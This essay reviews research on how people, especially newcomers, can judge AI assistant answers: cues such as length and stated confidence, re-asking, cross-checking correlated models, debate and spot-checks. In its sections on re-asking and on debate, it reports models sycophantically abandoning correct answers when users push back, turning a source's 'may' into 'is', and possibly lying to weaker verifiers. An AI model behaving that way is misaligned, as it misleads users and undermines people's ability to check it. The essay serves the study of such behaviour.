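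The mammogram was on the screen, so the radiologists only had to doubt the suggestion and compare it with the image, without finding or judging a source. Experience more than doubled their accuracy, but even the most experienced group went wrong more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated ratings rather than prose, so the percentages don't apply to chatbots. The experiment is still good evidence that experience reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it.

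People who doubt an answer don't always manage to correct it, either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's response. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Yet they tended to rate biased responses less favourably, which suggests that some sensed a problem but couldn't correct it. The direction of the effect on their answers is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain, with a plausible range for the odds ratio from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

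### Who gains and who pays

An assistant's answer may save a newcomer days of work, whereas an expert asking about her own subject could often have worked out or found the answer quickly. The newcomer therefore gains more from the assistant, but for the same reason, checking the answer takes her more effort.

Suppose the pharmacist can check the claim about the tablet in two minutes and would catch an error 95% of the time, while the traveller would need 45 minutes and would catch it half the time. If their time is worth £15 an hour and the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and we ignore right answers rejected by mistake, the check is worthwhile for the pharmacist if an error would cost more than about £11. For the traveller, the figure is £450, so she would do better to ask the pharmacist.

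Under these assumptions, it makes sense for newcomers to check less often, and that seems to be what happens in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their colleagues do, and that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to corroborate. But an error is no less harmful because it is hard to check, so newcomers can end up checking less on the claims where they most need help.

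In a small study reported in *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), four undergraduates (the novices) and four people with research experience (the experts) estimated how well AI models write code when the instructions are in languages such as Odia and Swahili. The novices took 5.9 minutes per question with ordinary chatbots and 13.7 with a tool that laid out its evidence and reasoning. The experts took about as long with either, at 10.7 and 10.3 minutes. The novices also rated the tool more useful than the experts did, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1.

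Perhaps the novices were quick with the chatbots because they had little to examine, and slowed down when they had evidence to work through. But eight people are too few to confirm this. The times also cover the whole task rather than just checking, the questions differed between the two tools, and everyone used the chatbots first.

Experts can find checking harder even slightly outside their specialty. In a pilot for their study, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in one branch of language-model research was often slower and made more errors when checking a report on a neighbouring branch. They give no figures for this, but say that a single difficult claim could take hours. They also found that a second checker from slightly outside the field often deferred to the first, so agreement between two such checkers is weaker evidence than it appears.

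Newcomers are at much less of a disadvantage when a reliable test can show them that something is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described what a program should do, and an AI assistant wrote the code. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. The tests then showed the students that the code failed, and they had to fix it.

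Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when it contained one of these planted bugs than when the assistant's own code had failed, in which case they more often rewrote their instructions. So beginners could often repair a small fault in nearly correct code once a test had exposed it. Because of the tests, they didn't have to become suspicious on their own or judge when to stop. The study doesn't show that the students would have noticed the bugs unaided, and it didn't include professional programmers for comparison. Most everyday questions have no such test, so the traveller, for example, can't run her itinerary to see which line fails.

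### Newcomers who know that they don't know

Some newcomers become more careful because they recognise their own ignorance. Two of the researchers in the think-aloud study said accepting information at face value was riskier when the topic was unfamiliar, and four others said checking was essential however well one knew the topic. One of the first two was looking into a type of evaluation that was new to her. She realised she was "just on the outside of this" and switched from trying to understand the topic to looking for its sources.

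She was less cautious in another situation, when she came across a method she had never heard of, guessed that it was useful, and didn't check it. Her lack of knowledge made her careful in one case and accepting in the other, which is a good reason not to expect newcomers to behave in any one way.

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT and found that novice AI users trusted it less than those with more expertise in AI. One gave limited experience with such tools as a reason for not using ChatGPT in a medical scenario. But people may be experienced with AI without knowing the subject they ask about, or the reverse. Most interviewees could generally tell when an answer was wrong if they knew the topic. Otherwise they searched the web or relied on intuition, and one noticed errors by their odd phrasing.

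The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggested that a little familiarity with a topic can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. People who know they don't understand the topic at least have a reason to look elsewhere.

She still has to do the other four jobs, or find someone who can. One finance student in the think-aloud study called a wordy answer he couldn't understand "just words without any meaning". He decided to ask his professor and searched the web in the meantime.

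## Judging an answer by its wording, confidence and explanation

The finance student could tell that he hadn't understood the answer, but most of what an assistant writes is easy to follow. A newcomer who doesn't look anything up has only the text to go on. She can notice how fluent, long and detailed it is, how certain it sounds, what reasons it gives and whether its parts agree with each other.

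Features like these are cues, which readers use to guess whether an answer is accurate. Goldman's ratio for an expert's endorsement also applies to cues. It is the share of right answers that have the cue divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. A cue with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, but it can still persuade people. Fluency probably has a ratio close to 1, since an assistant's true and false sentences are both polished.

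### How much readers can tell

A model often has some information about its own errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches the reader. Their 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o (all now well out of date) to exam-style or trivia questions, and estimated from the text alone the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the model's internal confidence, which for a multiple-choice question is the probability it assigns to the option it picks.

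Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence ranked such pairs correctly 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out useful information. Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not detectably better at judging answers about it.

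Readers did somewhat better in a more recent experiment. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults correct and false answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale of accuracy. The overall average was 3.5, which puts correct answers at about 3.9 and false ones at about 3.1, still just above the middle of the scale.

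That result may overstate how well people can judge an answer by reading it. The researchers had the models write the false answers on purpose, and the questions were general enough that some participants probably knew the truth already. In *When Should I Trust This?*, whether an answer was right accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in how far people thought it gave sufficient information.

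### Length and detail

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the model's explanations, from about nine words stating only how sure the model was to a paragraph of up to about 115 words. Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, their confidence was higher in the right one 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the short statements.

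Longer answers tend to be slightly less accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) had a model write biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the facts were right in 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in those of about 500 words. For descriptions of other subjects, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The number of errors grows faster than the error rate because longer answers also contain more facts. If a 100-word biography contains 10 facts and a 500-word one contains 50, a reader should expect about one false statement in every two short biographies and nearly five in each long one.

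Very short answers give the reader little to examine. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people recognized wrong answers as wrong an estimated 54% of the time when the answers were of medium length, 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long. Perhaps errors are harder to notice in a long answer. The best length presumably varies with the question, so a traveller can't use this as a rule, but she could ask for a plan that includes reasons and leaves out unnecessary description.

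Detail and clarity can also mislead. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of responses, one of which was objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy. Many chose the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Precise details do help a careful reader, because she can look them up. "Open 10 to 6" is no more likely to be true than "open most of the day", but if it is wrong, she can find out in a minute.

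Some people distrust long answers. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognised hallucinations. One mentioned "over explaining something simple, using big words to make it seem intelligent". This runs against the usual bias in favour of longer answers, but it may not help much in spotting errors, because an assistant that pads its false answers probably pads many of its true ones too.

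### How certain it sounds

Readers' confidence in an answer depends strongly on how certain it sounds. When Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin answers with "I am not sure", participants were much less confident in them than in answers that began with "I am somewhat sure". Participants were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure". Relying on this wording would help readers if it matched the model's internal confidence.

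To estimate the benefit, the researchers kept only the judgements where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as a hesitant explanation for a low-confidence answer. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own final answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. It would still help the traveller a lot, since she could spend her hour of checking on the doubtful claims. Designers have also tried to show the model's confidence on screen.

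The confidence that current models state doesn't yet reliably match their accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence exceeds accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and scored the confidence they stated for each answer. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81, and one that is 60% sure and wrong scores 0.36. Two models beat the human tester, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly.

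One reason may be that a model's stated confidence reflects commitment more than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found this in models explicitly instructed to rate how likely their answers were to be correct. In all three studies, researchers asked for the confidence ratings. In ordinary replies, where nobody has asked for a rating, a model can make a claim sound more certain when it rewords its source, a problem that *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) addresses. For example, a ferry company's notice that a sailing may run on Mondays could reach the traveller as a statement that it does.

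An assistant can also show uncertainty by declining to answer, but readers seem to make little use of this. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, some participants used a system that refused two or four of 18 questions. They didn't rate its other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They were right, because the researchers had assigned the refusals without regard to the quality of the other answers. With real assistants, refusals can be informative. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, declined often and was rarely wrong when it answered. Participants in the experiment disliked refusals and were more satisfied with false answers than with no answer.

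### What an explanation does to the reader

Assistants usually give reasons with their answers, which might help a reader find mistakes or might only make the answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in nine of those the participant submitted the same wrong answer. Participants' average confidence in these nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer. Participants said that explanations, sources and contradictions affected how much they relied on a reply.

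The researchers then tested these features on 308 American adults. They chose 12 factual questions, each with two possible answers. Fewer than half of a pilot group had got each question right. Participants answered eight of the questions with help from a fictional assistant, Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Four of Theta's replies were right and four were wrong. In each set of four, one reply gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added links to sources and one added both. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves, and nobody told them whether Theta was right.

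| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation raised agreement with right answers from 70% to 79% and with wrong answers from 73% to 80%, averaged over replies with and without sources. People who read an explanation therefore agreed with Theta about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8. For wrong answers without sources, an explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

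Sources were more useful. When an answer had no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The links were all real and mostly accurate, so the result doesn't apply to an assistant that invents its citations.

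Because Theta was wrong half the time on unusually hard questions, the percentages are a poor guide to how often people are misled in daily life. But the effect of explanations has held up in most later work. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't check the solution were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, if they saw the model's written-out reasoning or an explanation it produced afterwards. Only the dual explanation, a format assistants don't commonly use, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people caught far fewer wrong answers when a language model had written their supporting material than when they had a PDF to read, although the PDF took more work.

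In a smaller experiment, reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer related questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

One result, however, suggests that explanations can help people judge answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. With a model's explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the answer. The percentages fit groups of about 20 people answering ten questions each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but persuasion alone is unlikely to explain an improvement on both measures.

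The difference may lie in the questions. An LSAT logic question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Theta's explanations were mostly further facts, which participants couldn't check any better than the answer itself. This fits Goldman's distinction between statements a novice can verify and those she can't. If the assistant tells the traveller to leave at 9:40 because the walk takes 15 minutes and the ferry sails at 10:00, she can check that this leaves her five minutes to spare, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the ferry really sails at 10:00.

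The reasons a model gives also don't necessarily show how it reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study thought ChatGPT's replies described this process more or less faithfully. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed.

### Reading for contradictions

A contradiction is the best evidence of error that a newcomer can find in the text alone. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half.

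Participants agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Agreement was about 73% with no explanation, so the contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. The researchers found these contradictions in the replies rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which also used an assistant named Theta, found that inconsistency lowered people's confidence but didn't make their answers more accurate, perhaps because noticing a contradiction doesn't reveal which part is false.

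Deliberate reading should catch more than these participants did, and it takes no knowledge of the subject. The traveller can go through her itinerary place by place and check whether all the details about each one could be true together. Suppose, in a new version of the example, that Saturday's plan puts the cathedral five minutes' walk from her hotel and the harbour ten minutes' walk from the cathedral, while Sunday's plan allows 40 minutes to walk from the hotel to the harbour. She could walk there via the cathedral in 15 minutes, so at least one of the three times is wrong. Her museum visit is also planned for Monday, but a note at the end lists the museum as closed on Mondays.

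She should also check the arithmetic. If the ferry docks at 11:20, she can't join a tour at 11:15, and four tickets at £12 don't come to £36. She can't tell from these errors which figure is wrong, but she knows which ones to look up next.

The method misses false claims that are consistent with the rest of the answer. The original itinerary schedules the museum visit for Monday and lists the museum as open that day, so nothing clashes. A claim that appears only once, such as the one about the seasickness tablet, may have nothing to clash with. Most errors are probably consistent with the text around them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes the explanation that best fits that answer.

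Even a reader who spotted every contradiction would have found none in nine of the 12 wrong explanations in the Theta experiment, and none in the 12 right ones. The ratio for "no contradiction found" is therefore 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, which moves even odds that an answer is right only to 4 to 3. This figure is rough, since it comes from 24 explanations. The researchers had also asked the models to defend the wrong answers, so contradictions may be more or less common in ordinary errors. Still, finding a contradiction is clearly much more informative than finding none.

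### What gut feeling detects

People sometimes sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Of Ryser and colleagues' respondents who had encountered hallucinations, 5% said they had recognised them by intuition or common sense. The engineering students relied more on impressions, which just over half of their comments on spotting hallucinations described. The rest described verifying the answer. The most common warning sign was an answer that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. One student could notice when an answer was far from what they expected, even without knowing how to solve the problem.

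People can sense that an answer is wrong because they often know roughly what it should look like. A traveller who doesn't know the ferry fare would still be surprised by £400. But this intuition is only as good as the expectations behind it. On the Theta questions, which the researchers had picked because most people got them wrong, participants who saw just the answer agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. Overruling the assistant on a hunch didn't help in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues either. When participants changed a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

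A second kind of gut feeling comes from the wording. One of Gaba and colleagues' interviewees, for example, noticed ChatGPT's errors by their odd phrasing. This works only if false statements are worded more awkwardly than true ones. As models learn to phrase everything well, fewer wrong answers contain odd wording, so errors become harder to notice this way.

There is limited evidence of this weakening. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written errors. But the tasks and scoring methods also changed between rounds, so the result can't be attributed to better prose alone. A proper test would show the same readers errors from older and newer models on the same questions.

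Temperament seems to matter too. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated false answers only 0.72 points below true ones, compared with 0.93 for people who minded it less. People who want a question settled may be quicker to dismiss their doubts.

A feeling that something is off is still a good reason to check an answer, because the feeling takes no effort and the check may take only a minute. The lack of such a feeling is a much weaker reason to trust the answer. If an assistant says that a museum opens on Monday, the traveller won't find this odd even if it is wrong, since most other places open on Mondays.

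## Asking the assistant again, asking another one, and testing an answer piece by piece

Even if nothing in the itinerary looks odd, the traveller can ask the assistant whether it is sure, put the same question to a second assistant, or test a few of the itinerary's claims. The first two take a minute or less and feel like checks, but their value depends on how often they miss a wrong answer or cast doubt on a right one.

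### "Are you sure?"

A person asked "Are you sure?" can think back to where they learned the fact, but a model that doesn't search the web has no source to go back to and just writes a likely reply to the conversation so far.

Training affects how a model is likely to reply when a user questions its answer. Developers have people rate a model's replies, and Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, suggest that raters may prefer a model that apologizes and gives a new answer to one that insists, even when the first answer was right. They cite research from Anthropic in which human raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user sycophancy.

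To measure the effect, Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 maths and reasoning problems. They replied to each solution with "Are you sure?" in one run and "You are wrong!" in another, without adding any hints.

| Model | Right at first, of 200 | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 lost, 7 fixed | 14 lost, 11 fixed |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 lost, 6 fixed | 30 lost, 11 fixed |
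| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 lost, 10 fixed | 93 lost, 11 fixed |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 lost, 12 fixed | 14 lost, 18 fixed |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its right answers after the mild question, but far fewer after the flat contradiction. Claude did the opposite. A user who has learned what a changed answer means with one assistant therefore can't assume it means the same with another. Newer models have overtaken all four since early 2026, and their figures may be quite different.

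A user also learns little when an assistant stands by its answer. When asked if it was sure, Gemini kept 167 of its 169 right answers but failed to correct 24 of its 31 wrong ones. If it repeated those 24, about 87% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 84.5% of its original answers.

The user's wording matters partly because it may contain an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of suggesting an answer, using small open models. One, Qwen2.5-7B, got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, the model changed 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. A neutral request to answer again led to no corrections. When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected 57 of its wrong answers, and when the user stated a plausible wrong one, it changed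 77 of its right answers.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in two small models. Under pressure, they dropped about 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Part of this gap is expected, because a model that leaves a right answer can switch to many wrong ones, while a model that leaves a wrong answer has to find the right one.

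A newcomer who doesn't know the right answer can easily suggest a wrong one by accident. If she asks "The museum's open on Mondays, isn't it?", the assistant may simply agree. She can avoid suggesting an answer by asking "Which days is the museum closed?"

Asking a model to abstain when it isn't confident seems more useful than asking it to think again. Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B this instruction, and it abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice and 62% of those it had got right twice. At these rates, it still answered about 48 questions, and it had been getting about 43 of those right. That is about 90%, up from 58% before the instruction. A major drawback is that it also withheld about 70 answers that had been right, though a traveller who can look things up loses little when an assistant declines to answer. The result also comes from one small model and one set of questions.

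### The same question in a new conversation

A new conversation removes the pressure because it contains neither the earlier answer nor the user's doubt. Assistants choose their words partly at random, so the new answer may differ. If one answer is that the museum opens on Monday and the other is that it doesn't, the traveller has learned in a minute that at least one of them is wrong.

If the answers agree, she learns much less. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes between errors that vary when a question is asked again and errors that persist. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as persistent only if the model gives the same wrong answer, however worded, in all of 15 fresh attempts. Asking again can't expose such an error. Of the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice, a fresh conversation corrected none. Outside evidence did help. Across four models,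 one retrieved sentence corrected 90 of 111 persistent errors when it contained the answer, and 20 of 330 when it didn't.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed work by 53 people on a graduate computing course, who put the same hard questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so these highly consistent answers were only about four percentage points less likely to be wrong than its most common answers overall.

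GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller test of Anthropic's Claude models, using 48 questions asked ten times each, gave a similar result for the largest of them, Claude Opus 4.7. When Opus 4.7 repeated an answer at least 80% of the time, it was wrong in 36% of cases, compared with 42% overall. Repetition was a much better sign of accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was wrong in 20% of such cases, compared with 37% overall. These figures suggest that self-agreement is useful evidence with some models and nearly worthless with others, and an ordinary user can't tell which kind she is using.

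Some of the agreement came from the options' positions on the list rather than from the subject. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's usual answer stayed the same for only 56% of questions. A traveller who rewords her question probably tests the answer more thoroughly than one who pastes it in again.

People also have to notice a disagreement and interpret it correctly. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), showing several answers at once had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people found the system. In interviews, users described comparing the answers, but they didn't always take a disagreement as a bad sign, and variety could even make the model seem more knowledgeable.

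Telling people that language models are machines may help. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, inconsistency put people off an answer more if they had first watched a video that presented the models this way.

### A second assistant

One researcher in the think-aloud study was reassured when different assistants made the same point. How reassuring such agreement should be depends on how often the assistants make the same mistakes, as in Goldman's arithmetic.

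In an invented example, the traveller asks two assistants to check the same 400 yes-or-no claims about opening hours, and each gets 85% right and 60 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second assistant is wrong on 15% of the 60 claims the first got wrong (nine) and 15% of the 340 the first got right (51). If instead they share many errors, the second might repeat 36 of the first one's mistakes and make only 24 of its own, and still be right 85% of the time.

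| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 289 | 316 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 36 |
| They disagree | 102 | 48 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 97% | 90% |
| First assistant's errors that disagreement exposes | 51 of 60 | 24 of 60 |

Agreement between answers raises the chance that the answer is right from 85% to 97% if their errors are independent, but only to 90% if their errors are shared, which makes the remaining risk of a wrong answer more than three times as large.

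Disagreement is useful in both cases. With shared errors, the assistants disagree on 48 claims, and the first is wrong on half of them. By looking up those 48, the traveller finds 24 errors, whereas 48 claims picked at random would contain about seven. Comparing two assistants is therefore a good way to decide what to look up, but their agreement is a poor reason to stop checking, because 36 errors remain among the answers they agree on.

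Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better assistants may not make better cross-checks.

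Newer results also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. Ding found 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model got 90.5% right, so a user would have done better to ask that model than to poll all 15, provided they knew which one it was.

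None of these rates applies directly to the example, because they describe only cases in which both models are wrong. The 36 out of 60 also depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

Asking more and more assistants soon stops helping. If the errors of k answers have an average correlation of r with each other, the answers carry about as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

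independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that were judging the same items, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 of them, where independent errors would have predicted fewer than one.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between errors when small models made rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and by the formula that gives this figure, no number of answers could be worth more than about 1.7.

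Choosing assistants from different companies may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company had more similar errors, but only by about two to seven percentage points after adjusting for factors such as accuracy. In the estimation study, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

Multiple-choice tests may also overstate how much it helps to ask several assistants. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 leading models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that they all got wrong. But it found some open-ended maths and coding problems that they all got wrong, as well as some science questions once the answer options were removed. Most of what people ask an assistant is open-ended, and a vote among models can't produce the right answer if none of them gave it.

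The traveller should ask the second assistant her question without showing it the first answer. If she pastes in that answer and asks whether it is right, the second assistant may adopt it just because she supplied it. Including an argument for the answer may add to the risk. *Who Flips?* (2026) studies how models abandon correct answers after reading a coherent argument for a wrong one, without any pressure from a user.

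### What agreement does to people

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use several advisers at once. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet someone again. Of the 348 participants, 260 took part in a comparison of advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

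Three advisers were somewhat better than one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. There was no reliable difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers brought no further benefit, and when the five split three to two, people's answers didn't improve after they saw the advice.

Participants gave up right answers more often when the advice against them was unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba looked at cases in which a participant started with the right answer and at least two of three advisers were wrong. On the income task, participants kept their answer 60% of the time when one adviser dissented and 21% of the time when all three were wrong. The figures were 75% and 42% for the reoffending task, and 65% and 32% for the dating task.

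The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and the tasks were predictions rather than questions of fact, so the effects may be larger or smaller with chatbots. But the direction of the effects is worrying because assistants share many errors.

### Listening to two assistants argue

When the assistants in the example disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The traveller can look up a museum's hours, but for the seasickness tablet she might prefer to hear the case for each side, like the novice watching two experts in Goldman's account.

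Since 2018, researchers have studied "debate" as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge with less knowledge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2022, short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser if the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such text, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered unaided. Some of the judges in these studies were people and others were weaker models.

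*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, had more encouraging results. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The benefit was greatest for people who already held mainstream beliefs about the disease, though they presumably had less need of help.

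The newest human results come from Carro and colleagues, whose experiments involved 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among judges who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

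The improvement is probably real, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be between about 47% and 68%. The single adviser was also designed to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The traveller would do far better by simply believing an assistant that is right 85% of the time. Debate makes more sense for settling cases where two assistants already disagree, where it might improve her odds from 50% to a little under 60%.

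When Carro and colleagues pooled two of their experiments, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for judges overall. Small groups that gave more confident members' votes more weight were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Having another model check the answer isn't a dependable alternative. With no prior belief in its instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

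A traveller who has heard two assistants argue about the tablet and feels sure which one is right could still be wrong about a quarter of the time, which is too great a risk to take when choosing a medicine.

### Small checks with a known chance of success

Checking one small part of an answer is easier than judging the whole, and it can be safer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed some people a model's two leading answers to questions where its confidence was low. This helped them when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. Others answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, and their results didn't show this imbalance.

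A small check still leaves most of the answer unchecked, so the traveller needs to know how many checks are enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) address this problem in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, using an idea from computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover, who may be lying, tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier couldn't work out the answer alone, but can ask questions whose answers are easy to check. The paper treats the assistant as the prover and the user as the verifier, and allows for a user who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes.

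Their main example is a conference schedule that an assistant claims is free of conflicts. Before questioning it, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. Let J be the number of requirements. She picks one at random, asks the assistant to point out the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, and she has at least a 1 in J chance of picking it. A false claim therefore passes one check with probability at most

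1 − 1/J.

The assistant can't improve these odds by arguing well, because it doesn't choose the requirement and can't change the records.

The organiser may also misread an entry. Let c be the chance that she carries out a check correctly, and assume the worst, which is that every slip lets a false claim through. The limit then becomes

1 − c/J.

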